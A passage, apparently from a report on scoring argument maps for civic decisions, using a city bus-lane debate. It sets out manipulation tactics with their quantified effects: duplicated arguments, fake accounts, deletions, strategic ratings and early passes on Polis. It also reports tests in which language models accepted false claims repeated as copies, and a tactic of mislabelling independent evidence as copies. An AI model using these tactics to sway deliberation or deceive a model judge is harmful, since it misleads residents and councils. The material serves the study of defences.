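Recalibrating a map's scores requires earlier maps whose claims have since proved true or false. Suppose a transport agency has 100 finished maps that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and 72 of their claims proved true. The agency could then report a new score of 0.56 as a probability of about 0.72. With 100 maps, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 25, it is about 18 points, so the true figure could be between 54% and 90%.

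Software can make better use of a small set by fitting one smooth curve to all the scores. A common choice is Platt scaling, which has only two numbers to learn:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *c*))

The software chooses *a* and *c* to fit the known cases. *LProp* (2026), which estimates the risk that a language model's answer is wrong, fits a curve of this kind with between 103 and 123 labelled examples. It requires *a* to be positive, so the curve never changes the order of the cases. No curve can separate true claims from false ones if both get the same mix of scores. In Stan and Napoletano's results with two hostile members, recalibration brought the majority vote's ECE to almost zero, meaning that its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but its answers were still right only 37% of the time.

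Recalibration can also make well-calibrated scores worse. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied Platt scaling to several models' confidence on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) dataset. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.170 to 0.031, but raised that of a smaller, already well-calibrated DeepSeek model from 0.030 to 0.124. A team should therefore check that the correction helps on labelled cases that were not used to fit it.

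The earlier cases must also resemble the new one. In the claim sets that Freedman's team built, half the claims are true. Suppose a method recalibrated on them gives a claim a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. If only 20% of the claims that a council examines are true, the odds should be a quarter as high, which gives a probability of about 0.37. Even this correction assumes that true claims get the same range of scores in both settings, and that false claims do too.

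Stan and Napoletano tested how well track records carry over to another subject by learning them on two of their claim sets and applying them to the third. The results were better calibrated than a majority vote on all three sets. But the expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulClaim was 0.096, compared with 0.016 to 0.044 across all the sets, depending on how the cases were grouped, when the method could learn from each set.

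Forecasting platforms come closest to supplying suitable test cases for public questions. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), ForecastBench continuously collects questions about events that haven't happened yet and scores people and models as the answers become known. Nobody can look up the answers in advance, as they can with tests built from exam questions and common misconceptions. A team could map hundreds of these questions, recalibrate the maps' scores on those that resolve first and test the scores on the rest. The maps would need to beat simpler methods, such as taking the median forecast of twelve language models, which was about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters in a 2024 study described in the same paper.

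A city council with one bus-lane map has no comparable past cases for recalibrating its scores. The same combination of residents, arguments and rating method may never recur, and the outcome arrives a year after the decision. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that forecasting by judgment is most valuable where there is too little data to build a statistical model, and those questions also have the fewest past cases for recalibration. If the council changes the prompt, the model or the combination rule between maps, its old scores are no longer a guide to the new ones.

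The council's best chance of gathering enough cases for recalibration is to standardise with other cities. Several cities could use the same software and settings to map claims such as "this lane will cut average bus journey times by at least 5% within a year", measure the results and pool their cases. They would have to record every map, including those for schemes that failed. They would also lack outcomes for lanes that nobody built, which probably had the lowest scores, so the recalibration would be least reliable for low scores.

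## How a participant or an outsider can steer the score

Recalibration assumes that a new map resembles the old ones, but a map that someone has tried to influence may not. The bus-lane map has only three arguments and a handful of ratings, so a shopkeeper who wants to keep the parking spaces or a contractor who hopes to build the lane could easily move its score a long way.

### Ways to move the score

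The table shows how a supporter of the lane could shift the root's DF-QuAD score from 0.56 by making one change at a time.

| Change | New score | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Split pro A into two arguments, each rated 0.5 | 0.61 | Two arguments that cite the same data |
| Add a copy or paraphrase of pro A | 0.64 | Similar text, or the same original source if the map records sources |
| Get pro A's rating raised from 0.6 to 1 | 0.70 | Extreme ratings, if the site keeps individual votes |
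| Create five accounts that rate con C at 0, after five residents gave it an average of 0.6 | 0.71 | New accounts with identical votes |
| Add an objection to con C, rated 0.6 | 0.74 | A new argument that looks like ordinary debate |
| Start the root at 0.8 | 0.82 | None, unless the map displays the starting score |
| Delete con C | 0.86 | None, unless the site logs deletions |
| Reword the claim as "won't make average journeys longer" | 0.94 | The old wording, if the site keeps it |

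Any participant on a typical debate site can make the first five changes, but usually only whoever runs the map can make the last three. An outsider without an account can still plant a press release that software later retrieves as evidence.

None of these traces proves bad faith, since two residents can add the same pilot without noticing. A moderator can often correct the map without determining the motive, because a duplicate needs merging whether or not somebody added it on purpose.

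Software should keep a permanent record of deletions because they can change the score so much. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system in which people review arguments written by AI agents. If a reviewer rejects an argument, the software leaves it out of the calculation but keeps it in the record. The system's formula gives an unchallenged argument a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, so cutting its base score from 1 to 0 removes less than a third of its strength. Rejection therefore matters even more there than under DF-QuAD. Arguments that reviewers add always start with a base score of 0.85. Under that policy, one new con would lower the bus-lane map's root from 0.56 to 0.39 before anyone had rated the con.

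### One objection against any number of copies

Under DF-QuAD, a supporter who keeps copying pro A can never get the root to 0.70, but a single objection to con C can raise it to 0.74. An objection such as "the neighbouring town's lane was too short to matter", rated 0.6, lowers con C from 0.6 to 0.24, the same effect as the reply "but our pilot worked". The attackers' product rises from 0.40 to 0.76, while the supporters' product stays at 0.28.

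An objection to con C rated only 0.47 would be enough to raise the root to 0.70. Copies of that objection would push con C towards 0 and the root towards 0.86, so the limit of 0.70 applies only to copies placed beside pro A.

The lane's opponents gain less from this tactic. Attacking pro A with an objection rated 0.6 lowers the root to 0.43, about the same as adding one copy of con C (0.44). More copies of con C would lower it towards 0.36. The objection to con C has such a large effect because con C is the only argument against the lane, whereas pro A and pro B both support it.

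The best tactic also depends on the combination rule. Under quadratic energy, objecting to con C raises the root's score from 0.541 to only 0.587, while adding one copy of pro A raises it to 0.724. A council that chooses DF-QuAD to limit flooding should therefore look closely at any reply to a side's only strong argument.

Software can find such weak points automatically. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* describes how to search for changes in base scores that would put arguments in a desired order, with the user choosing which scores may change. The purpose is to explain a result, but the same search would help a manipulator. For the bus lane, these are the smallest single changes that bring the root down to 0.5, the ArgLLM cut-off:

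| Number | Current value | Value that brings the root to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Root's starting score | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Con C | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Pro A | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Pro B | 0.30 | 0 |

On a lightly used site, one person could steer the score. If five people rate con C on Kialo's scale and one of them changes their rating from 1 to 4, con C rises to 0.75 and the root falls to 0.485.

### Copies that persuade a language model

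When a language model rates the arguments, a manipulator can try to influence the model instead of the formula. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how four models responded to repeated news reports. It used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how many they accepted after reading reports that appeared to come from different outlets. The last column shows the results when a note told the model that the three copies were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

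| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report had a large effect on the two small models, and the note didn't significantly change their answers. Gemini Flash already accepted most single reports, so copies could add little. The note had some effect on Gemini Flash, especially with ten copies, when its acceptance fell to 20%.

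Gemini Pro followed the note, but it gave three reports labelled as copies less weight than one unlabelled report. It accepted 64% of the claims after the single report and none after the three copies. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people when they carried the note. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A manipulator could exploit this by falsely labelling an opponent's independent evidence as copies.

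These models are well behind the best current ones, which handled repeated reports almost perfectly when the prompt gave exact correlations. But a manipulator has no reason to supply the correlations and may try to hide them.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a precise definition of a report that should have no effect. In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many. Bara calls an added report *Z* an "epistemic Sybil" if it tells us nothing more about the fact in question, Θ, once we know the existing reports *R*:

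*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows *R*. The definition covers both a verbatim copy and a paraphrase by a new AI agent, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A second reading of the same document may fall outside the definition, because it can pick up something the first missed.

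To measure the damage, Bara had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from a short memo. One method combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated an interval that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so in only 26.3%, because the extra estimates made the interval much narrower but hardly made the combined estimate more accurate.

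Correcting for the shared memo kept coverage between 85% and 94%. Also correcting for the model's tendency to repeat its own reading errors brought coverage to about 95%. When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, coverage was 92.7% whether the reports were treated as independent or corrected for shared sources, so the problem came from the shared source rather than the number of reports.

Some error is unavoidable because text alone can't always reveal a shared source. Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that they are right is 0.70 if the second is a copy of the first, and 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845 if they are independent. A rule that uses only the text of the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

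Software that groups similar reports can make this worse. In another of Bara's tests, changing only the wording of the explanations shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while raising the real number of sources from one to four shifted it by only 0.04, which could have been chance. The differences in wording were artificial, but language models make this kind of rewording very easy.

### Withholding arguments and misreporting ratings

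People can also influence a map by leaving arguments out. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes a game in which two players take turns adding arguments. On each turn, a player must add arguments that produce the outcome they want, or lose. Neither player knows which arguments the other has in reserve, so keeping arguments private is an advantage.

An opponent of the bus lane could use this advantage by waiting until just before the map closes to add an objection to pro A. If the objection is rated 0.6, the root score falls to 0.43. If a supporter had time to add a reply rated 0.8, the root score would recover to 0.53. A council can reduce the benefit of waiting by leaving time for replies, or by showing the score with and without any argument that nobody had a chance to answer.

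Researchers in "argumentation mechanism design" look for rules under which honesty is each participant's best strategy. They first found conditions under which one cautious rule achieves this, but they assumed that people could hide arguments but not lie about them, and that each person wanted as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan and Larson consider people who care about a particular argument, and give the first analysis of lying. Their model is closer to the bus-lane debate, where a campaigner would willingly lose every minor argument to win at the root.

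*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how a judge can learn from arguments that both sides have selected. A politician asks two economists for historical examples of how productivity changed after a minimum wage rise. One economist has 32 examples and the other has 8. If each must submit four, both can, so the politician learns nothing from the number submitted. But if the politician favours examples from countries with seven-letter names, the economist with 32 is more likely to have some, even though the length of the name is irrelevant.

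In principle, such rules can work well. Suppose the politician publishes a random ranking of every possible set of four examples, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. The first economist can choose from 35,960 sets and the second from 70, so the first wins 99.8% of the time. But the politician has to check that every example is genuine and that having more examples means being right. A bus driver with one photograph of a faulty sensor would lose this contest to a contractor with dozens of weak but genuine examples.

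Ratings are easier to misreport than evidence, because nobody can check what a resident thinks. Suppose five residents rate con C at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If the one who chose 0.4 changes it to 0, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and the root rises from 0.56 to 0.60. The median stays at 0.6, so this exaggeration would have no effect if the map used medians. Medians offer less protection when people care more about the root than about the argument they are rating. If the resident who thinks con C deserves 0.8 still wants the lane and rates it 0, the median falls to 0.5 and the root rises to 0.61.

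*Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) studies three ways to combine people's judgments when each person marks every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The group's result can never accept an argument that a member rejects, or reject one that a member accepts. In most cases, members can still get a result they prefer by lying. Under the most cautious method, however, such lies never leave other members worse off. That method might suit a small jury, but on a public map one resident could force any argument to "undecided" by disagreeing with everyone else about it.

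A site could also check for inconsistent ratings. The model by Ganzer and colleagues compares a participant's direct rating of a proposal with the rating that their other answers imply. A mismatch might expose someone who is rating strategically, but the check would miss anyone careful enough to keep their false answers consistent. It would also flag an honest resident who wants a sports centre but regrets its effect on the neighbourhood's historic character.

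### Influence on real participation platforms

There is little evidence of deliberate manipulation on real platforms. For *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected 271 conversations from Polis, a platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and software groups them by their votes. Gelauff excluded two conversations because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. Manipulation could have gone undetected in the rest, since coordinated voting can look like agreement.

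The data contain much more evidence about the influence of the people who run a conversation. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed in detail, organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted. About half of the conversations with a known moderation policy showed participants' statements only after a moderator had approved them. Participants weren't told whether their statements had been accepted or rejected, and the exported data had no explicit log of these decisions.

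Polis also decides which statement each person sees next, by drawing at random with weights. According to Gelauff, the weight is:

[(1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes so far, *p* is (passes + 1)/(*S* + 2), *a* is (agreements + 1)/(*S* + 2), and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates the groups. When *E* is 0, a new statement has a weight of (0.5 × 0.5 × 9)² ≈ 5.1. If the first five people pass, the weight drops to (1/7 × 1/7 × 5)² ≈ 0.01, nearly 500 times lower. If all five agree instead, the weight rises from 5.1 to about 13.5.

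Five accomplices who arrive early could therefore cause a statement to be shown only rarely by passing on it, and their passes would look harmless in the voting record. Disagreement also lowers a statement's chance of being shown. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agrees with gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagrees with, if *E* is the same. The formula applied from 2018 until early 2025, when a software bug began giving every statement an equal chance of being shown. It has applied again since July 2026.

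When an argument map shows participants only some of its arguments, they can't rate or answer the rest. Polis has the same problem, although it doesn't compute a score for a root claim.

Where few people vote, a rule meant to screen out arguments with few ratings can let a handful of votes decide the result. In *Citizen support aggregation methods for participatory platforms*, Serramia, Ganzer and colleagues (2019) examined 10,860 proposals on Barcelona's Decidim site. Only 910 had at least one argument and at least one like or dislike. The researchers tested a method that ignores any argument with fewer than 30% as many ratings as the most-rated one. For one proposal, this left a single argument against it, with four likes, and the method rejected the proposal. A second method, which took account of the links between arguments, accepted it.

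Once an argument has four ratings, the threshold is 1.2, which excludes every argument with only one rating. Four friends could therefore exclude those arguments by all liking one of their own. The researchers don't suggest that anyone planned this.

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulated coordinated attacks on a poll with 1,000 voters, each of whom saw up to 20 arguments on each side. The simulation assumed perfect identity checks, so nobody could vote twice. Voters still saw as wide a range of reasons as before when attackers linked ordinary arguments to a popular one to make them more visible, but the range collapsed when attackers flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same few reasons.

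Without attackers, the arguments shown to a typical voter covered about 82% of the reasons raised so far. When a quarter of the electorate flooded the poll, coverage fell to 22% if every link between arguments had equal weight, and to 37% if a link's weight depended on how many different people had asserted it. When the attackers tried to get around the second weighting rule by having groups of 50 endorse the same links, coverage recovered to 76%, because they could no longer produce as many separate arguments.

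Most of the damage came from repetition. Equally active attackers who gave varied reasons reduced coverage only to 75%. The voters were simulated, so these percentages don't predict results in a real city, but the simulation shows that identity checks alone can't stop real people from coordinating.

### Defences and their cost to honest minorities

Recording the original source of each argument is the most direct defence against copies, but it gives people a reason to lie. Bara points out that if independent evidence counts for more, participants gain by hiding what their reports have in common. An honest whistleblower may also be unable to name a source, because a city engineer who leaks the sensor logs, for example, could lose their job. A trusted clerk could check the source privately and publish only whether it is separate from the others. Bara suggests that cryptography might eventually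 do this without a clerk, but nobody has worked out how to make honest disclosure in everyone's interest.

Software can remove copies without anyone's cooperation. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into real news articles and showed a model only one report from each group of detected copies. Their detector combined text similarity with a check on how many names, figures and quotations were new. With phi4 as the judge, acceptance of false claims fell from 67% to 14% when the copies were rewrites, and to 34% when the rewriter also invented details. For verbatim copies it fell from 57% to 9%, but this overstates the method's benefit because the same text detector had found those copies.

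Removing copies also led phi4 to accept 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 3.2 to accept 10 points fewer. It did not help against liars who coordinated without copying each other. The detector recognised only 17% of pairs of different articles that journalists had written from the same source, so it cannot replace a record of where the information came from.

A stricter rule is to accept a claim only if two apparently independent sources report it. In the test, this rule rejected every true claim that had a single source, which was half of the true claims, but accepted 99% of the lies told by two coordinated sources. For the bus lane, it would reject the report of the only driver who saw the faulty sensor and accept a story two campaigners had agreed on.

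Any rule that counts people needs identity checks, which make it harder to create extra accounts. These checks can also keep out residents who lack the right documents or fear their employer. A site can exclude fewer people by verifying identities privately and letting participants post under pseudonyms. DDP2P, the decentralised platform on which Syed and colleagues propose to run their system, instead has participants vouch for one another. Newcomers who know few people may struggle to find someone to vouch for them.

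Limits on influence have similar drawbacks. Counting the distinct people behind a link reduces the effect of repeated copies, but it also gives very little weight to the first resident who notices a real connection. Requiring a minimum number of ratings limits the influence of arguments that hardly anyone has assessed, but it can hide a correct objection raised by a minority. A safer version keeps such arguments visible, marks them as having few ratings, and reports the score both with and without them. Weighting people by their track record also puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they don't have one yet.

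A sensitivity report, which lists the smallest changes that would alter the verdict, excludes nobody. It can also protect a minority by showing that the result depends on one objection that few people rated, which the council can then investigate. Its main drawback is that manipulators can use it to find which ratings to target. The council can avoid this by collecting ratings before it displays any score and publishing the report after voting closes. If the report shows that one voter's ratings or one unanswered objection could change the verdict, the council should check those ratings or that objection before acting on the score.

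## Showing the result: AI summaries of contested questions

Most residents will never open the bus-lane map. They will read a summary of it on the council's website, or ask an AI assistant what people think of the lane. The person or model writing the summary has to choose which arguments to include, decide which ones are the same, and order and word them. The writer then either states a verdict or leaves readers to infer one. Any of these steps can mislead readers, even if every rating on the map is sound.

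### What "most arguments" can mean

Suppose the council invites comments on the lane and receives 1,000. A shopkeepers' group has written a template letter against the lane, and 350 people send 600 copies of it between them. Another 400 people each write one comment in favour. The letter gives three reasons: the neighbouring town's lane changed nothing, shops will lose parking, and delivery vans will have nowhere to stop. The supporters give two, the pilot and the planners' forecast.

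| What the council counts | For the lane | Against the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 400 | 600 |
| People who commented | 400 | 350 |
| Distinct reasons | 2 | 3 |
| Strength of the evidence on journey times (DF-QuAD's two forces) | 0.72 | 0.60 |

"Most arguments favour the lane" fits a count of people or evidence, while "most arguments are against the lane" fits a count of comments or reasons. A summary that doesn't specify what it counts could use either sentence.

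The right count depends on what the reader wants to know. The 350 people who sent the letter are good evidence that many residents object, but their letters contain only one piece of evidence about journey times. Even the count of people may not reflect the city as a whole, because residents choose whether to comment.

Real consultations can be far more lopsided. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on rules that 44 US federal agencies proposed or adopted between 2016 and 2026. A single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew 25 million, many with text supplied by organised campaigns. The researchers' software therefore grouped near-identical comments before extracting any claims. It could link only about 18% of all comments to a reply from the agency, but when it counted each group of near-identical comments once, the figure was between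 27% and 87%, depending on the agency. By choosing how to count, a journalist could use the same data to argue that agencies ignore the public, or an agency could use it to argue that it listens.

### Sorting and merging the reasons

The number of distinct reasons depends on who merges them. If the council treats parking and delivery vans as one complaint about kerb space, each side has two reasons and the opponents lose their lead.

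Language models sort people's reasons very differently, even when they agree on who supports or opposes a proposal. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. On a sample the researchers had labelled, each model correctly identified support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time on average. But all four models agreed on the main theme of only 1.4% of the comments, and for 78% they gave three or four different themes.

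Some of this disagreement is only about wording. For a comment from a convenience store worker, the models' labels were "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact", which many readers would count as two themes at most. But the models still disagreed when they had to choose from 17 themes that experts had compiled. All four agreed on 30% of the comments, and they matched the researchers' choice of theme between 41% and 70% of the time. So a sentence such as "the most common concern was food waste" may depend on which model the agency used.

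Ranking themes by frequency can also favour organised groups. In the federal comments, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal authority, while individuals spread theirs over many subjects. A list of the top few themes could leave out much of what individuals wrote.

Najera and colleagues recommend keeping each model's label beside the comment so that a reviewer can see the alternatives. In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia (2026) propose a similar safeguard for merging near-duplicate claims. Their software would link each merged claim to the original posts and give readers a map instead of an overall summary. A shopkeeper whose point about vans had been merged into "kerb space" could then find it and object. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested the design with users.

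A model that writes the arguments itself, without reading any comments, may produce a milder debate than the real one. Spangher and colleagues asked several models, the newest of which was GPT-5, to comment on 558 proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a real commenter's. The table compares GPT-5-mini's claims with people's.

| Type of claim | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
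| Opposes the proposal outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Suggests changing the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Argues about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argues from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies and least often with labour unions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, agreed with 68% of the government's claims and 38% of the unions'. Telling a model to write as a member of a particular group changed its position more than its choice of arguments.

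### Who gets left out

Models do better when given people's actual words, but their summaries still favour common views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise Americans' opinions. On two of the questions, tariffs and how AI is changing people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

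People who thought they were in a minority got lower scores from every summarising model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software identified the minority by their unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size didn't cause the gaps.

These gaps are small, but an average can hide the complete omission of a rare point. If one driver in 1,000 reports a faulty sensor, a summary can drop the report and still represent nearly everyone well. It is also hard to tell whose views need protecting. There was little overlap between the participants who felt they were in a minority and those the software picked out. One participant who felt in the minority had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed. Another made the very unusual argument that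 tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but did not consider this a minority view.

A speaker's place in a long debate can also affect whether a summary includes them. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise European Parliament debates and checked how well the summaries represented each speaker. The models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly by including more of what those parties' members said.

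An instruction to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. The effect of speaking order fell significantly with all five models when each speech was summarised separately, under headings such as "position" and "argument", and the results were then combined. The differences between parties and languages remained. The test with Americans' opinions found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because those opinions were short and the summaries didn't have to record who held them.

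Summaries can also change the tone of what they include. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models changed the framing of their source in 21.86% of cases and gave too much weight to its opening in 5.94%. Framing here means whether the text sounded positive, negative or neutral, so a calm summary of an angry letter counts as a change even if it is fair to the letter's argument.

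### Comparing a debate's map with its summary's map

Standard tests of summaries measure how closely the words or meanings match the source. A summary can do well on such a test even if it reverses a speaker's position, because most of the words are still the same. In April 2026, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, proposed using weighted argument maps instead. The method works like this:

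1. Make each provision of the proposal under debate a root claim with a starting score of 0.5.
2. Have a model read pairs of statements from the transcript and label each pair as support, attack or neither. Give every argument a base score of 0.2.
3. Build a second map in the same way from the summary, with the same provisions as roots.
4. Score both maps with DF-QuAD and compare them.

The team defined five measures. Two describe a single map: the share of arguments that connect to any provision, and the share of arguments bearing on a provision that favour it (the "pro-con ratio"). The other three compare the two maps by counting how many provisions keep the same status under a logical test that ignores the scores, how many have scores on the same side of 0.5 in both maps, and how many have scores that differ by no more than 0.1.

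The data came from European Parliament debates between 2006 and 2008. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku summarised two of them, and Haiku built the maps. The table shows the main results, with BERTScore, a standard measure of how similar texts are in meaning, for comparison.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
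| Average pro-con ratio (0.53 and 0.50 in the debates themselves) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Provisions on the same side of 0.5 | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Provisions within 0.1 of the original score | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

BERTScore hardly distinguishes the summaries, but the maps differ a lot. In a sample of seven provisions from the second debate, the transcript's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.60, while those from Haiku's summary ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, which made contested provisions look almost unanimous. The logical test didn't help here because no provision passed it in the first place, so every summary got a perfect mark.

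One of these provisions called for the EU to continue a programme to improve regulation. It scored 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary contained five statements mapped as support and six mapped as attacks. Haiku's contained three mapped as support and one mapped as an attack, a complaint that the report under debate favoured large companies.

DF-QuAD probably exaggerates the shift, because a large number of arguments on both sides pulls the root towards 0.5. A provision with 30 pros and 20 cons, each with a strength of 0.2, scores 0.505, while a proportionate summary with three of those pros and two of the cons scores 0.564. But this effect can't explain a score of 0.89. The root can rise from 0.5 to 0.89 only if the cons have a combined force of at most 0.22, barely more than that of one unchallenged argument. Either Haiku's summary or the map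 of it must have left out almost all the opposition.

Errors in the map may explain some of the differences in the scores. On a test set of 481 pairs, Haiku's labels matched the human ones 68% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other on only 77%. Some of the map's links also look doubtful. For example, it counts a speaker's remark that isolation is not an option as support for the regulation programme. Mapping the same transcript several times would show how much the scores vary without any summarising. Because the percentages come from only two debates, they are best read as an illustration of the method, which at least lets a reader see which arguments disappeared.

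### What summaries do to readers' opinions

A one-sided summary can change people's opinions even when the balanced sources are on the same page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. On every page, four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, drawn entirely from those results, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

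On a six-point scale, the benefit summary made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than they were without a summary, and the harm summary made them 0.40 points less favourable. The harm summary also changed people's intentions and policy support by about 0.35 points each, while the benefit summary had no significant effect on either. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

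The effects were modest, and the researchers measured them immediately after people had looked at a page with no working links. They didn't test a balanced summary, so the results are stronger evidence about the danger of selecting one side than about summaries in general. Still, everyone had access to the same facts, so selection alone was enough to produce the effects.

People may not notice that a summary has influenced them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people on Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews to the summaries, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected their judgment. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. A council therefore can't find out just by asking residents whether its summary is swaying them.

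### How readers treat scores and confident wording

Showing readers the argument map should in theory help them judge a conclusion for themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI. Half the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score for each answer, and a third saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was high. A fourth saw a scored argument map built with the ArgLLM method.

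Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, but the single score and the map did not. Both the score and the map made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the map searched the internet less and opened fewer of the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. It seems a detailed map can make people feel that somebody has already done the checking.

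The scores in that experiment came from the model's own estimates, which are often too confident. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's reported confidence is more closely related to how committed it is to an answer than to whether the answer is correct.

Replacing the number with words creates another problem, because the same words can affect people differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often three models were wrong when they expressed near-certainty with phrases such as "I am 100% sure". They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw the start of a model's answers to hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, and chose whether to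 rely on the answer or look it up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's very confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| People relied on very confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues treat the last row as the risk that someone will rely on a confident wrong answer. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the same calculation gives 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

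The models used more cautious wording in Japanese than in English, which ought to have reduced the risk. But the same people were more likely to rely on a cautious answer in Japanese than in English, apparently because "I think" is so common in Japanese that it conveys less doubt. A city that publishes its summary in several languages can't assume that "the lane will probably help" will have the same effect in all of them.

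Leaving out any sign of confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain statement, such as "the answer is...", even more than on an emphatic one. So a summary that says the lane will shorten journeys, without the score, may be more persuasive than one that shows 0.56.

### Should an assistant give a score?

People who want assistants to show scores argue that a visible number is easier to challenge than a hidden one. Residents can't tell how far an answer leans towards the bus lane, or why, unless it shows the 0.56 score and the ratings behind it, which they can then dispute. A recorded score can also be compared with the outcome later. An assistant that refuses to give a verdict may still imply one through its choice and order of arguments.

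Others worry that the number looks more precise than it is, and that an assistant used by many people could push all of them in the same direction. The second decimal place of 0.56 means very little, since using a different combination rule or splitting one argument into two would change it. A single score also hides who disagrees. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI systems used in public debate should represent minority views faithfully and shouldn't present differing views as a false consensus.

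The medical experiment weakens the case for showing scores, because people who saw the map checked less. But it wasn't a full test of whether people can challenge a map, because the answers were fixed and most people know little about the subject. A resident who travels the bus route every day could more easily spot a bad argument. Some evidence suggests that people like such displays. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a discussion tool that lists points of agreement and open questions beside an argument map. All 12 people who tried it said it helped them consider several perspectives, though one found the map harder to understand than the lists. The trial had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone reached better conclusions.

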